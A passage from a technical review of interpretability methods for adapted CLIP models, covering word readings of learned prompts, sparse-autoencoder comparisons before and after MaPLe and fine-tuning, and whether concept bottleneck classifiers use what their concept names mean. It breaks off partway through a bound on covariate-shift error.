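Kamiya and colleagues read the class embedding that the text encoder outputs, not the vectors it takes as input. This solves part of the problem, because two prompts that produce the same class embeddings classify every image the same way and now also get the same reading. Their method, PromptSpLiCE, takes SpLiCE, the earlier method for writing CLIP's image vectors as sums of words, and applies it to the class embeddings before and after prompt learning.

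The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most frequent words in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web. The text encoder turns each word into a vector $c_j$. As in SpLiCE, the method removes the component that the text vectors share by subtracting the average word vector $\mu$, here from both the words and the class embedding $z$, and scales the results to length one:

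$$\tilde c_j = \frac{c_j - \mu}{\|c_j - \mu\|}, \qquad \tilde z = \frac{z - \mu}{\|z - \mu\|}$$

It then looks for weights $a_j$ that are never negative and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j a_j \tilde c_j - \tilde z\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty pushes most weights to zero. The words with the largest weights form the reading.

Kamiya and colleagues applied this to CoOp on 11 datasets, with 16 images per class and "a photo of a" as the starting point. Training improved accuracy on every dataset, by as much as 60.3 percentage points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos in ten classes. They counted how many of each class's ten top words stayed in the top ten, and how many fell below rank 100:

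| Dataset | Stayed in the top ten | Fell below rank 100 |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photos) | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.8 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet (general objects) | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| OxfordPets (pet breeds) | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. Other classes kept more of their obvious words. "Fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top for the Fiat convertible class, although "poles" and "typewriter" rose. The video store class kept "dvd", "store" and "cinema".

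### Did the concepts change, or only the fit?

A classifier is unlikely to get much better at recognising cropland by replacing "farmland" with "baseball", so the simplest explanation is that the words don't describe the class embedding very well. The reconstruction has a cosine of 0.98 with the original embedding, but it needs about 450 words, and Kamiya and colleagues didn't measure how much the top ten contribute to it.

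Even 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the reconstruction adds the average word vector $\mu$ back in before the comparison. If this shared component makes up 64% of the embedding's squared length, a reconstruction with no words would have a cosine of 0.80. This version of CLIP uses embeddings of 1,024 numbers. By a standard estimate for this kind of fit, a sum of 450 directions chosen from 10,000 random ones reaches a cosine of about 0.9 with any centred vector, or about 0.96 once the shared component is added back. A random dictionary of the same size would be an easy control to run, and it might come close to the real one.

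Correlated words add another problem. If two words have a cosine of $c$ after centring, moving a weight of $\varepsilon$ from one to the other changes the sum by only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

At $c$ = 0.95, moving a weight of 0.1 shifts the vector by only 0.03, which the error of the fit can easily hide. Kamiya and colleagues warn about such exchanges, which may explain why "orchid" ranked lower for the class "moon orchid" while "orchids" stayed near the top. They explain "defend" less well, since it's hardly a near-synonym of "farmland". Words like "defend" may instead appear because their vectors happen to point the same way as a part of the learned embedding that no word describes. Kamiya and colleagues also suspect that the dictionary has too few words for satellite photos.

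Some of the change may not affect the predictions at all. If training adds the same vector $u$ to every class embedding, every class score for an image $f$ rises by $f \cdot u$, and the softmax doesn't change:

$$\frac{\exp((f \cdot w_i + f \cdot u)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((f \cdot w_j + f \cdot u)/\tau)} = \frac{\exp(f \cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(f \cdot w_j/\tau)}$$

For cosines this holds only approximately, because adding $u$ also changes the lengths of the embeddings. A shared prompt could easily cause such a shift. "Baseman" also rose for the texture class "lined", which has little in common with cropland. Both prompts started from "a photo of a", and moving away from that phrase might raise the same words whatever the classes are. The template can also affect the reading before training, when "photo" was one of the top ten words for "lined". Subtracting each dataset's average class embedding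 before the fit would remove most of what the classes share.

Kamiya and colleagues offer a geometric reason why unexpected words might rise. Let $s$ be the cosine between the image vector $f$ and the class embedding $z$. The effect of adding a little of word $j$ to the embedding is proportional to

$$f \cdot \tilde c_j - s\,(z \cdot \tilde c_j)$$

This is the formula for CLIP's concept sensitivity with the image vector and the class embedding swapped, so increasing the weight of a word that the embedding already points toward, such as "farmland", changes little. A word that adds something new in the direction of the photos can help more. But CoOp adjusts the prompt vectors and doesn't use these weights, so the formula only shows what would help if CoOp could adjust the weights directly. One could still evaluate the formula for "baseman" on photos of cropland. If the result isn't clearly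 positive, this argument can't explain why the word rose.

### Controls for a changed profile

The figure of 1.6 surviving words needs a baseline. One option is to add noise to a class embedding, too little to change any prediction, and fit the words again. If only a few of the top ten words remain, the fit is unstable and 1.6 means little. A stricter baseline moves the original embedding as far as training did, but in a random direction. If about 1.6 words remain in this case too, the count reflects only the distance the embedding moved, not the direction.

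Training a second prompt from a different random seed tests whether the words depend on the seed. Suppose the two prompts classify images equally well and in nearly the same way. If "defend" appears in both readings, the data or the starting phrase probably produced it, and a different starting phrase would help tell which. If it appears in only one, it's an accident of that run. Kamiya and colleagues analysed a single training configuration, so their results don't show how much the words vary between runs.

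None of this would show that the classifier uses the words. Kamiya and colleagues say they ran no intervention. A direct test would be to rebuild every class embedding from its top ten words, measure the classifier's accuracy, and compare it with the accuracy using ten random words fitted to the same embedding. One could also remove "baseman" from the cropland embedding and check whether the classifier recognises cropland less often than after an equally large random change.

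Kamiya and colleagues report that datasets with larger changes in the word weights also had larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. With only 11 datasets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.90, and EuroSAT is an extreme point that may account for much of the correlation. The correlation could also have a simpler explanation. Where the original prompt works badly, training has more to correct and moves the embeddings further, so any description of them changes more. If the distance between the old and new embeddings predicts the gains equally well, the word weights add no information about the gains.

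### Keeping the prompt near named attributes

One can also try to keep a prompt meaningful from the start instead of translating it after training. This has a practical benefit too, because learned vectors can become too specific to the training classes. *PRE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared CoOp with hand-written prompts on eight datasets. CoOp raised accuracy on the classes it trained on from 68.8% to 83.3%, but lowered it from 74.4% to 66.9% on other classes from the same datasets.

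*Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* adds a penalty for moving away from a description. For each class, it averages the text embeddings of several phrases, such as "a photo of a forest, which contains dense tree canopy", into a fixed vector $t_i^{\text{con}}$. Training then minimises

$$\text{classification error} + 0.5 \times \text{average of } \big(1 - \cos(w_i,\, t_i^{\text{con}})\big)$$

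When classifying, the method also mixes in a 10% share of the scores that the descriptions would give by themselves. The paper tested the two parts separately on EuroSAT, with four images per class:

| Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 79.8% | 56.3% |
| Penalty only | 79.9% | 56.6% |
| Description scores only | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Both | 79.7% | 60.6% |

The penalty alone barely changed the results. Combined with the description scores, it added 1.8 points on new classes, but this comes from one random seed, so it could be chance. Most of the gain seems to come from using the fixed descriptions in the classification. The paper also acknowledges that it never measured how much closer the class embeddings moved to the descriptions, so it's unclear how well the penalty aligned the two.

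If it did work, it would guarantee a high cosine between the class embedding and the average of the phrases. The phrases repeat the class name several times, so an embedding could be close to their average because of "forest" without reflecting "tree canopy". For the pet breeds, the phrases were templates like "Siamese cat texture", which describe almost nothing. Even when the cosine is high, the rest of the embedding can affect the prediction. At a cosine of 0.95, the part of the embedding perpendicular to the average has a length of 0.31. If an image vector has a cosine of 0.2 with that part, the part adds 0.06 to the class score, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 500 at CLIP's lowest temperature.

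The objective also has the same form as the one Khashabi and colleagues used to make prompts read like unrelated text. They constrained the prompt before it entered the network, where small changes can have large effects. Constraining the class embedding instead leaves less room for it to match unrelated phrases and still classify well. Still, the obvious control is to attach each class to another class's phrases, or to random words, and see whether accuracy falls.

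Ghosal, Basu and colleagues (2024) ran a control of this kind for a different method, *IntCoOp*. They used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to give each training image an adjective, such as "green" for a tree frog. A small network learned to predict the adjective's vector from the image, and the method inserted this vector before the class name in the prompt. A further penalty pulled the finished prompt's embedding toward those of hand-written phrases containing the adjective. When they deliberately gave the training images wrong adjectives, such as "green" for a cheese pizza, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on trained and new ImageNet classes fell from 74.3% to 63.3%. This is lower than the 70.2% of plain CLIP, which uses no such adjectives.

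The adjectives therefore matter during training, unlike the unrelated texts in GPT-2's prompts. This doesn't quite show that the trained classifier relies on them, because the wrong adjectives also corrupted the phrases that the class embeddings had to match. As further evidence, Ghosal and colleagues report that the predicted vectors closely resemble BLIP-2's adjectives on test images. This resemblance supports the label, but the network was trained to produce it, and BLIP-2's adjectives can be odd, such as "affluent" for a satellite photo.

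For any one image, the method inserts the same adjective vector into the prompts of all classes. If "green" shifted every class embedding equally, the shift would cancel in the softmax and leave the prediction unchanged. The adjective can affect the prediction only if its effect differs between class names, for example if "green" makes "tree frog" fit the photo better but "bullfrog" worse. One could test this by keeping the trained model and the photo fixed, replacing "green" with "brown" in the prompts, and comparing how much the two frogs' scores change.

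## Does few-shot adaptation teach new concepts or reconnect old ones?

Reading words from a class embedding covers only the text side of CLIP. To explain why an adapted model classified a photo as a zebra, one also needs concept vectors for images, and often the only ones available come from the model before adaptation. Whether those vectors still apply depends on whether adaptation taught the model to detect new features or linked features it could already detect to new classes.

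Let $f$ be an image vector and $w$ a class embedding before adaptation, and let $f'$ and $w'$ be the same two vectors afterwards, all of length one. The class score changes by

$$w' \cdot f' - w \cdot f = (w' - w)\cdot f + w' \cdot (f' - f)$$

The $w' - w$ term comes from comparing the old image vector with a new class embedding, which is reconnection. The $f' - f$ term comes from a change in the image vector, which could be a new feature or an old feature that now responds more strongly.

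If adaptation only reconnects existing concepts, a stripes vector from the original model still detects stripes, and remeasuring the class's sensitivity to it is enough. But if the encoder learned to detect the faint brown shadow stripes that help tell a plains zebra from other species, no concept vector from the original model would represent them. An explanation using those vectors would leave the shadow stripes out or credit their effect to a similar concept, such as ordinary stripes.

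Before CLIP, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) examined this question for MAML, a method that trains a network so that a few steps of gradient descent are enough for a new task. The network's features hardly changed during those steps, and freezing them worked about as well. But *Meta-ticket* (2022) points out that a variant called BOIL, which adapts the features, did better than MAML when the new tasks came from a different dataset. Old features may therefore be enough only for familiar kinds of images.

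### One dictionary for two models

CoOp can't settle the question for images because it doesn't change the image encoder, so $f' = f$ and all of its gains come from reconnection. *MaPLe* (2022) adds learned vectors to both encoders, at the input and in the first few layers. Small trained projections compute the image-side vectors from the text-side ones, so the two sets change together. Training adjusts only the learned vectors and the projections (*Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, 2025). When *MaPLe* tested the two sides separately on 11 datasets, learned vectors helped more in the text encoder than in the image encoder. This fits reconnection, but it doesn't show what happened to the image features.

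Lim and colleagues looked at the image features directly. They trained their sparse autoencoder, PatchSAE, on the original CLIP's activations for ImageNet photos, taken from layer 11 of the image encoder's 12 layers. Because MaPLe doesn't change CLIP's weights, they applied the same dictionary of 49,152 entries to both models. They counted an entry as active in an image patch if its value exceeded 0.2, and for each class they ranked the entries by the number of patches in which they were active. They then counted the entries that ranked in the top 50 in both models, those that fell from the top 50 in CLIP to below the top 100 in MaPLe, and those that rose from below the top 100 to the top 50.

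MaPLe learned from a few examples of half the classes in each dataset. These are the results for that half, with the average counts per class. The counts are normalised, so their proportions matter more than their size:

| Dataset | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy | Stayed high | Dropped | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| DTD | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
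| OxfordPets | 85.4% | 92.0% | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| StanfordCars | 53.5% | 56.2% | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet | 69.9% | 73.8% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| UCF101 | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| SUN397 | 68.7% | 77.9% | 11.20 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FGVCAircraft | 21.7% | 31.2% | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Food101 | 84.9% | 87.3% | 11.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
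| Caltech101 | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 points while almost none of the top entries changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from new links between existing concepts and classes. The clear exception is EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos, where accuracy rose by about as much but more than a third of the entries that ranked high afterwards had ranked low before. That share is an average over only five classes. Lim and colleagues examined some of these classes and found that the entries that rose seemed specific to the class, while those that dropped seemed irrelevant. They take this as early evidence that adaptation can also make a model detect more than it did before.

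Averaged over the 11 datasets, MaPLe raised accuracy from 63.2% to 75.8% on the half of the classes it trained on, but only from 69.4% to 69.5% on the other half, which it never trained on. If it had made the image encoder better at seeing flowers or textures in general, we would expect some improvement on untrained flowers and textures too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the learned text prompt may have harmed the untrained classes and hidden a benefit from the image side. On EuroSAT, 2.3 entries per untrained class also rose, but accuracy on those classes fell from 62.4% to 55.8%, so an entry that becomes prominent after adaptation doesn't necessarily help.

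### Do the shared entries affect the prediction?

To test whether the entries matter, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with a reconstruction from the dictionary and switched entries on or off. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.25% with the original activations and 64.82% with the reconstruction from all the entries. With every entry off, it was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Switching off the entries most active for a class lowered accuracy sharply. Switching off random entries, or entries common across the whole dataset, made little difference unless many were switched off.

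The random entries are too easy a control, for the same reason as random directions. An average patch has only about 149 active entries, so 100 random entries would include an average of 0.3 active ones. The entries common across the dataset are a better control because they are often active. But an entry that is active for every class can't do much to distinguish the classes, so choosing these entries partly guarantees the result. A harder control would switch off random entries that are active in the same photo and have similar values.

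Choosing the entries by class may also give the classifier part of the answer. For example, if a mask applied to a photo of a hen keeps only the entries typical of hens, it removes whatever else is in the photo.

That hint is the same for both models, so it matters less in a comparison. With the same number of entries switched on, MaPLe classified better than CLIP, and in some examples two entries were enough for MaPLe to be right where CLIP was wrong. If MaPLe's advantage came entirely from new features, it should have vanished once only familiar entries remained, so at least part of the gain comes from using old features better. The kept entries may still have different values in the two models, since the counts ignore how strongly an entry responds above the threshold. Scoring CLIP's image vectors with MaPLe's class embeddings, which gives $w' \cdot f$, would avoid this problem and measure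 reconnection alone.

### Could the dictionary have shown a new concept?

Every entry in the dictionary came from the original CLIP's activations, so the 4.1 entries that rose on EuroSAT are things CLIP could already detect in ImageNet photos. They are new only as prominent features of the EuroSAT classes. A dictionary trained before adaptation has no entry for a direction that only the adapted model uses.

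Suppose adaptation adds such a direction $u$ with strength $\beta$, so the activation becomes $z + \beta u$. If $e_i$ is the encoder vector of entry $i$, the entry's input changes by

$$\beta\,(e_i \cdot u)$$

As calculated earlier, if the dictionary's entries pointed in random directions, the best match for a new direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15. With $\beta = 1$ and unit-length encoder vectors, an entry that started at zero would reach at most about 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2. A new direction five times as strong as the threshold could therefore leave every such entry inactive, and most of it would end up in the reconstruction error. Real encoder vectors aren't random, and a new feature may resemble an old one, but then it would appear under the old feature's label.

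The reconstruction error also matters. Rebuilding the activations from the dictionary lowers CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points, while MaPLe's entire gain on the ImageNet classes it was trained on is 3.9 points. What the dictionary misses could therefore hide a gain of that size.

Lim and colleagues checked in two ways whether the dictionary transfers to MaPLe. Whether they chose the top entries with CLIP's or MaPLe's activations made no significant difference to the masking results on any of the 11 datasets. They also trained a second dictionary on MaPLe after adapting it to ImageNet, and the results were similar with either dictionary and either model. But ImageNet is a poor dataset for finding new concepts, because few top entries changed there. A more informative test would be to train a dictionary on the model adapted to EuroSAT. That test would need a baseline, since two dictionaries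 trained on the same unadapted model can also differ a lot.

A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, doesn't fully solve the problem. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), its limited number of active entries mostly represent features the models share and rarely those that fine-tuning added. *Delta-Crosscoder* therefore reserves some entries for the difference between the two models and trains them to predict that difference without the shared entries. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead tracks how feature directions rotate from one stage of training to the next.

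### What happens when the weights change

Fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights, so there is less reason to expect an old dictionary to fit. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained a dictionary on original CLIP and applied it to versions fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set. Two of these versions had a penalty to limit how their image vectors changed. One penalised any change at all. The other, SAE-FT, penalised entries that had been inactive for the same image in original CLIP, along with

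$$\|\Delta r - W_d\,\Delta s\|^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in the image vector, $\Delta s$ is the change in the entries' values, and $W_d$ holds the dictionary's directions. The expression measures how much of $\Delta r$ the dictionary can't describe. The same measurement would be useful for MaPLe.

| Model | Variance not reconstructed | Entries preserved | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted photos |
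|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 22% | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Average of the weights of both | 65% | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change | 23% | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 25% | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The last column averages results over four image collections, including sketches, that differ from ordinary ImageNet photos. After ordinary fine-tuning, reconstructions from original CLIP's dictionary were worse than reconstructing nothing, so an explanation that applied that dictionary to the fine-tuned model would mean very little.

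Yet the models that stayed close to the old features were at least as accurate, so learning ImageNet didn't require such large changes. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and of weight averaging from other papers, so small differences may reflect the training set-up. The same pattern appeared on FMoW, a collection of satellite photos, where the original CLIP scored 20.4%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.6%, and both penalties reached 69.2%. But the penalties discourage new features without preventing them, and Morelli and colleagues counted preserved entries on ImageNet, so the satellite models may have changed more.

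In one example of reweighting from SAE-FT, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. The entry for schooners was the most active, followed by the one for pirate ships. After fine-tuning, both were still active but in the reverse order, and the model gave the right answer.

The 128% doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning created new concepts. If it had merely rotated all the activations together, the old dictionary would fail although no information had changed. Morelli and colleagues also report centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images and ignores rotation. It fell from 1.00 to 0.40, so more than a rotation took place. But losing features lowers CKA too. If a model has $d$ independent features of equal strength and fine-tuning keeps only $m$ of them,

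$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{m/d}$$

which is 0.40 when it keeps 16% of them and adds none.

Counting entries can also exaggerate a change. With the penalty on any change, CKA stayed at 1.00 and the dictionary fitted almost as well as before, but a third of the entries changed. The autoencoder allows only a fixed number of active entries, so a slight shift can replace an entry near the cut-off with another.

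Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found that fine-tuning vision transformers reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers, a result closer to loss than to learning. They fine-tuned three models, including CLIP, on 200 bird species and on microscope images of eight kinds of blood cells. They then labelled each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common words best matched the images that activated it most. After fine-tuning on the blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures and fewer had labels for objects and activities.

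On the birds, CLIP's late layers shifted strongly toward natural things, while DINOv2 hardly changed but was more accurate (87% to CLIP's 80%). Good performance on a new task evidently doesn't require learning new concepts if pretraining has already supplied the ones needed. The blood cells caused a larger shift in all three models. But the neurons were named using images of everyday objects, scenes and textures. A neuron that had learned to detect a cell nucleus might only get a label like "purple", so this method could miss new concepts for the same reason as a fixed dictionary.

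### Reading the change in the weights

One can avoid the choice of images by examining the weights. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, did this for CLIP's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. The matrix that determines what a head moves can be written as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

When the head reads direction $u_i$, it writes direction $v_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Gentile and colleagues describe each written direction as a sum of a few words, much as SpLiCE does for image vectors, but they favor words related to each other.

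They fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds, both by updating all the weights and by using LoRA, which learns a small correction to them. The directions the heads wrote stayed very similar. They then applied the same method to the difference between the new weights and the old ones. A language model judged most of the resulting descriptions relevant to the task. The descriptions for flowers included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

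The similar directions are weaker evidence for reuse than they seem. A small change to a large matrix barely rotates its dominant directions unless several have nearly equal strengths, so the similarity mainly shows that the change was small, and a small change can still determine predictions. The flower words also need a control with shuffled labels, since they may only reflect what was in the photos rather than what the model learned about the classes.

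Gentile and colleagues also reweighted existing directions by hand, strengthening those whose words resembled a task's class names. This raised accuracy on Flowers102 from 76.5% to 77.5%, while random reweighting gave 76.4%. Reweighting existing directions can help, but matching words to class names improves accuracy far less than training on examples usually does.

The two hypotheses also aren't fully separate in the weights. If fine-tuning adds a term $\sigma uv^{\top}$ to a head, the head starts writing $v$ whenever it reads $u$. Both directions may have existed before, in which case the change is a new connection within this layer, but it can act as a new feature for later layers. For example, a detector for shadow stripes would be a new connection between features for lines, brown and low contrast. Whether a change counts as a new concept therefore depends on the layer. Lim and colleagues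 examined the second-to-last layer, so their result covers whatever MaPLe's learned vectors built in the layers below, to the extent that the dictionary could express it.

### Stable images and changing words

The stability of the image features is compatible with Kamiya and colleagues' finding that only 1.6 of a class's ten top words survived prompt learning. The word counts describe the class embedding $w$, while Lim and colleagues' counts describe the image activations behind $f$. If adaptation reconnects old features to new classes, the class embeddings should change and the image features should not.

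The studies also used different versions of CLIP and different adaptation methods, and their measures err in opposite directions. Similar words can replace each other in the fit, which exaggerates the turnover. Adding up active patches over a whole class hides small changes and ignores how strongly each entry responds. The counts probably overstate the contrast between text and images.

Both studies found the largest change on EuroSAT and the second largest on DTD, but their rankings of the other datasets differ. OxfordPets and StanfordCars had the fewest newly prominent words but came third and fourth for newly prominent image entries (StanfordCars tied with ImageNet). The rank correlation over all 11 datasets is only about 0.2. EuroSAT may stand out partly because neither study's dictionary suits satellite photos.

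CoOp's 60-point gain on EuroSAT is the most direct evidence on whether satellite photos require new image features. Its image encoder was frozen, so reconnection alone can produce a very large gain even on unfamiliar images. MaPLe may still have used the entries that rose. One could test this by resetting those entries to their original CLIP values, keeping MaPLe's class embeddings, and measuring how much of MaPLe's gain remains.

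## Does a classifier built on named concepts use what the names mean?

Explaining a model after it has been adapted means searching for concepts it may not contain. A concept bottleneck instead builds concepts into the model as a layer of named scores, such as 0.9 for "stripes" and 0.1 for "wheels", from which the classifier must make its decision. The prediction therefore depends on the scores, but the score named "stripes" may not measure stripes.

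### How a bottleneck works

The first models of this kind, from 2020, needed training images with a label for every concept. A post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids most of that work by keeping a pretrained encoder frozen and adding two small layers. The encoder turns an image into an activation $a$ of $d$ numbers. A concept projection $P$, a matrix with one concept vector per row, turns the activation into K concept scores, and a linear classifier $W$ turns those into class scores:

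$$c = Pa, \qquad y = Wc$$

Concept $j$ contributes $W_{kj}c_j$ to the score of class $k$. A penalty during training usually pushes many of the weights in $W$ to zero, which leaves a shorter list of concepts for each class. (Prototype-based classifiers compare the image with stored examples instead.)

The concept vectors can come from an auxiliary dataset or a vision-language model. In an auxiliary dataset such as Broden, the images already have concept labels, so a probe can learn "striped" there and then score the zebra photos. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe three ways to use a vision-language model. LaBo uses CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's text directly as the score. Label-free bottlenecks train on CLIP's similarities for the task's own images. VLG-CBM trains on yes-or-no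 labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text describes. A language model often writes the list of concepts from the class names.

Building a classifier on named concepts is attractive when labelled images are scarce, because the concept vectors can come from text and the images are needed only to set the final weights. LaBo's developers reported in 2023 that with one image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate on average than linear classifiers trained directly on the image vectors, and about as accurate with more data. But a language model had written LaBo's concepts from the class names, so LaBo started with information that the linear classifiers lacked. The gain shows that this information helps, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses each concept as its name suggests.

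### Why meaningless concepts can work

Random concepts, used earlier to check explanations of an existing model, can also replace the bottleneck itself. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and three concepts called "stripes", "hooves" and "mane" have the arbitrary vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Their dot products with the activation give scores of 4, 2 and 7. Half the sum of the first two scores is 3 and half their difference is 1, so the classifier can recover the activation whatever the concepts are called.

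Now take the zebra weights from earlier, (0.2, 1.0), which give this activation a score of 1.6. The bottleneck reproduces the score for every possible activation with

$$0.6 \times \text{stripes} - 0.4 \times \text{hooves} = 0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1.6$$

A user would conclude that stripes are evidence for a zebra and hooves are evidence against it. Swapping the two names would reverse the explanation without changing any prediction.

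The third score adds a different problem because it always equals 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The weights (−0.9, −0.9, 1.0) therefore also give 1.6, but now stripes count against a zebra. A penalty on the weights may not determine which set is chosen. The weights (0.6, −0.4, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0.4) have the same sum of absolute values and give the same predictions, but the second set doesn't use "stripes". This ambiguity would remain even if all three names were correct.

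Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general case. Suppose all activations lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ span the subspace and $z$ holds $m$ numbers. The concept scores are then $c = PUz$. If the $m$ columns of $PU$ are independent, one can solve for $z$ and recover the activation:

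$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}c$$

Here † denotes the pseudoinverse, which solves a consistent set of equations even when there are more equations than unknowns. When $P$ is random and K is at least $m$, its columns are independent with probability 1. A classifier on K random concepts can therefore exactly match any linear classifier on the original activations.

Real activations don't fit neatly into a small subspace, but Schmalwasser and colleagues cite evidence that they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. If so, a theorem about random projections implies that the number of concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with $d$. Recovery is therefore possible in principle, though perhaps not for a linear classifier.

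Experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier can recover enough information from random vectors to classify images well. They built bottlenecks from random vectors instead of real concepts for CUB (photos of bird species), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photos of everyday things) and Elements (synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes). As they added random vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the activations fell. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

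In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result from the fact that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, since $W(Pa) = (WP)a$. Their linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. They conclude that the concept layer is redundant, which is true only if there are enough concepts, because each class's combined weights have to be a mixture of the K concept vectors. With five concepts and 100 classes, the bottleneck does constrain the classifier, so a fair control uses as many random concepts as real ones.

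Fitting the training examples is even easier when there are few of them. The activations of N training images span at most N dimensions, so N random concepts are enough to recover them all. Recovering the activations of new images can take more concepts.

### Descriptions made of random letters

A similar result had already appeared for classifiers with no trained concept layer. One popular method asks GPT-3 to describe each class, turns the descriptions into phrases like "waffle, which has a grid pattern", and averages CLIP's scores for how similar an image is to each phrase. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, a method they called WaffleCLIP. Over eight datasets, average accuracy was 58.57% with the random text and 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions, compared with 57.34% for CLIP's ordinary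 prompt. On two other versions of CLIP, the random text was slightly less accurate than the descriptions, at 68.95% against 69.14% on one and 54.20% against 54.77% on the other.

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many phrasings. Every phrase still included the class name, so the result doesn't show that word meanings have no effect on CLIP's predictions. Some added words clearly helped, since accuracy rose from 40.78% to 48.86% when the prompts described the EuroSAT classes as kinds of "land use". But if a few-shot bottleneck is no more accurate than the same class names with random descriptors, its accuracy is no evidence that the descriptions matter.

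### Measuring the concepts directly

Since accuracy can't show whether the names are right, Schmalwasser and colleagues compare the concept scores with true concept labels. They call a projection faithful if it minimizes the error against those labels on the task's images. Faithfulness in this sense measures concept alignment and doesn't show what the classifier uses.

They used Elements because its true concepts are known. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. For each bottleneck, they trained a classifier on the concept scores and also applied a fixed rule that gives the right class when the concepts are right. The first four rows use true labels from different sets of images, and the rest use the task's own images:

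| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images where every object has the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images where at least one object has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
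| DINOv3 (another vision model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect every time, even when the fixed rule did little better than the 3% expected from guessing. It had learned to predict the class from whatever information the scores contained.

Concept accuracy can mislead too. It is only 70% in the second row, but the fixed rule works. The concept vectors were nearly the same as those learned from the task's images, with an average cosine of 0.97, so the images were probably ranked correctly but the threshold for calling a concept present was wrong. Grounding DINO's 85% accuracy, by contrast, makes it look much better than it is. If the classes combine, say, 3 shapes, 3 colours and 4 textures, each image has 3 of the 10 concepts, so a labeller that always answers "absent" is right 70% of the time.

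A low cosine isn't conclusive either. The bottleneck trained on noisy labels recognised the concepts with 98% accuracy, although its vectors had an average cosine of only 0.02 with the reference vectors. This may be because part of a vector can be perpendicular to all the activations, and that part affects the cosine without affecting any score.

### When the concept photos come from elsewhere

The failure with abstract patterns comes from what statisticians call covariate shift: the concept means the same thing in both sets of images, but the images look different. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt an existing upper bound on the resulting error:

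$$\text{task error} \le \text{error on the concept photos} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \text{two further terms}$$

The further terms cover sampling error and the error of the best projection for both sets together, which they assume to be small. The divergence $\hat d$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets apart. If this classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

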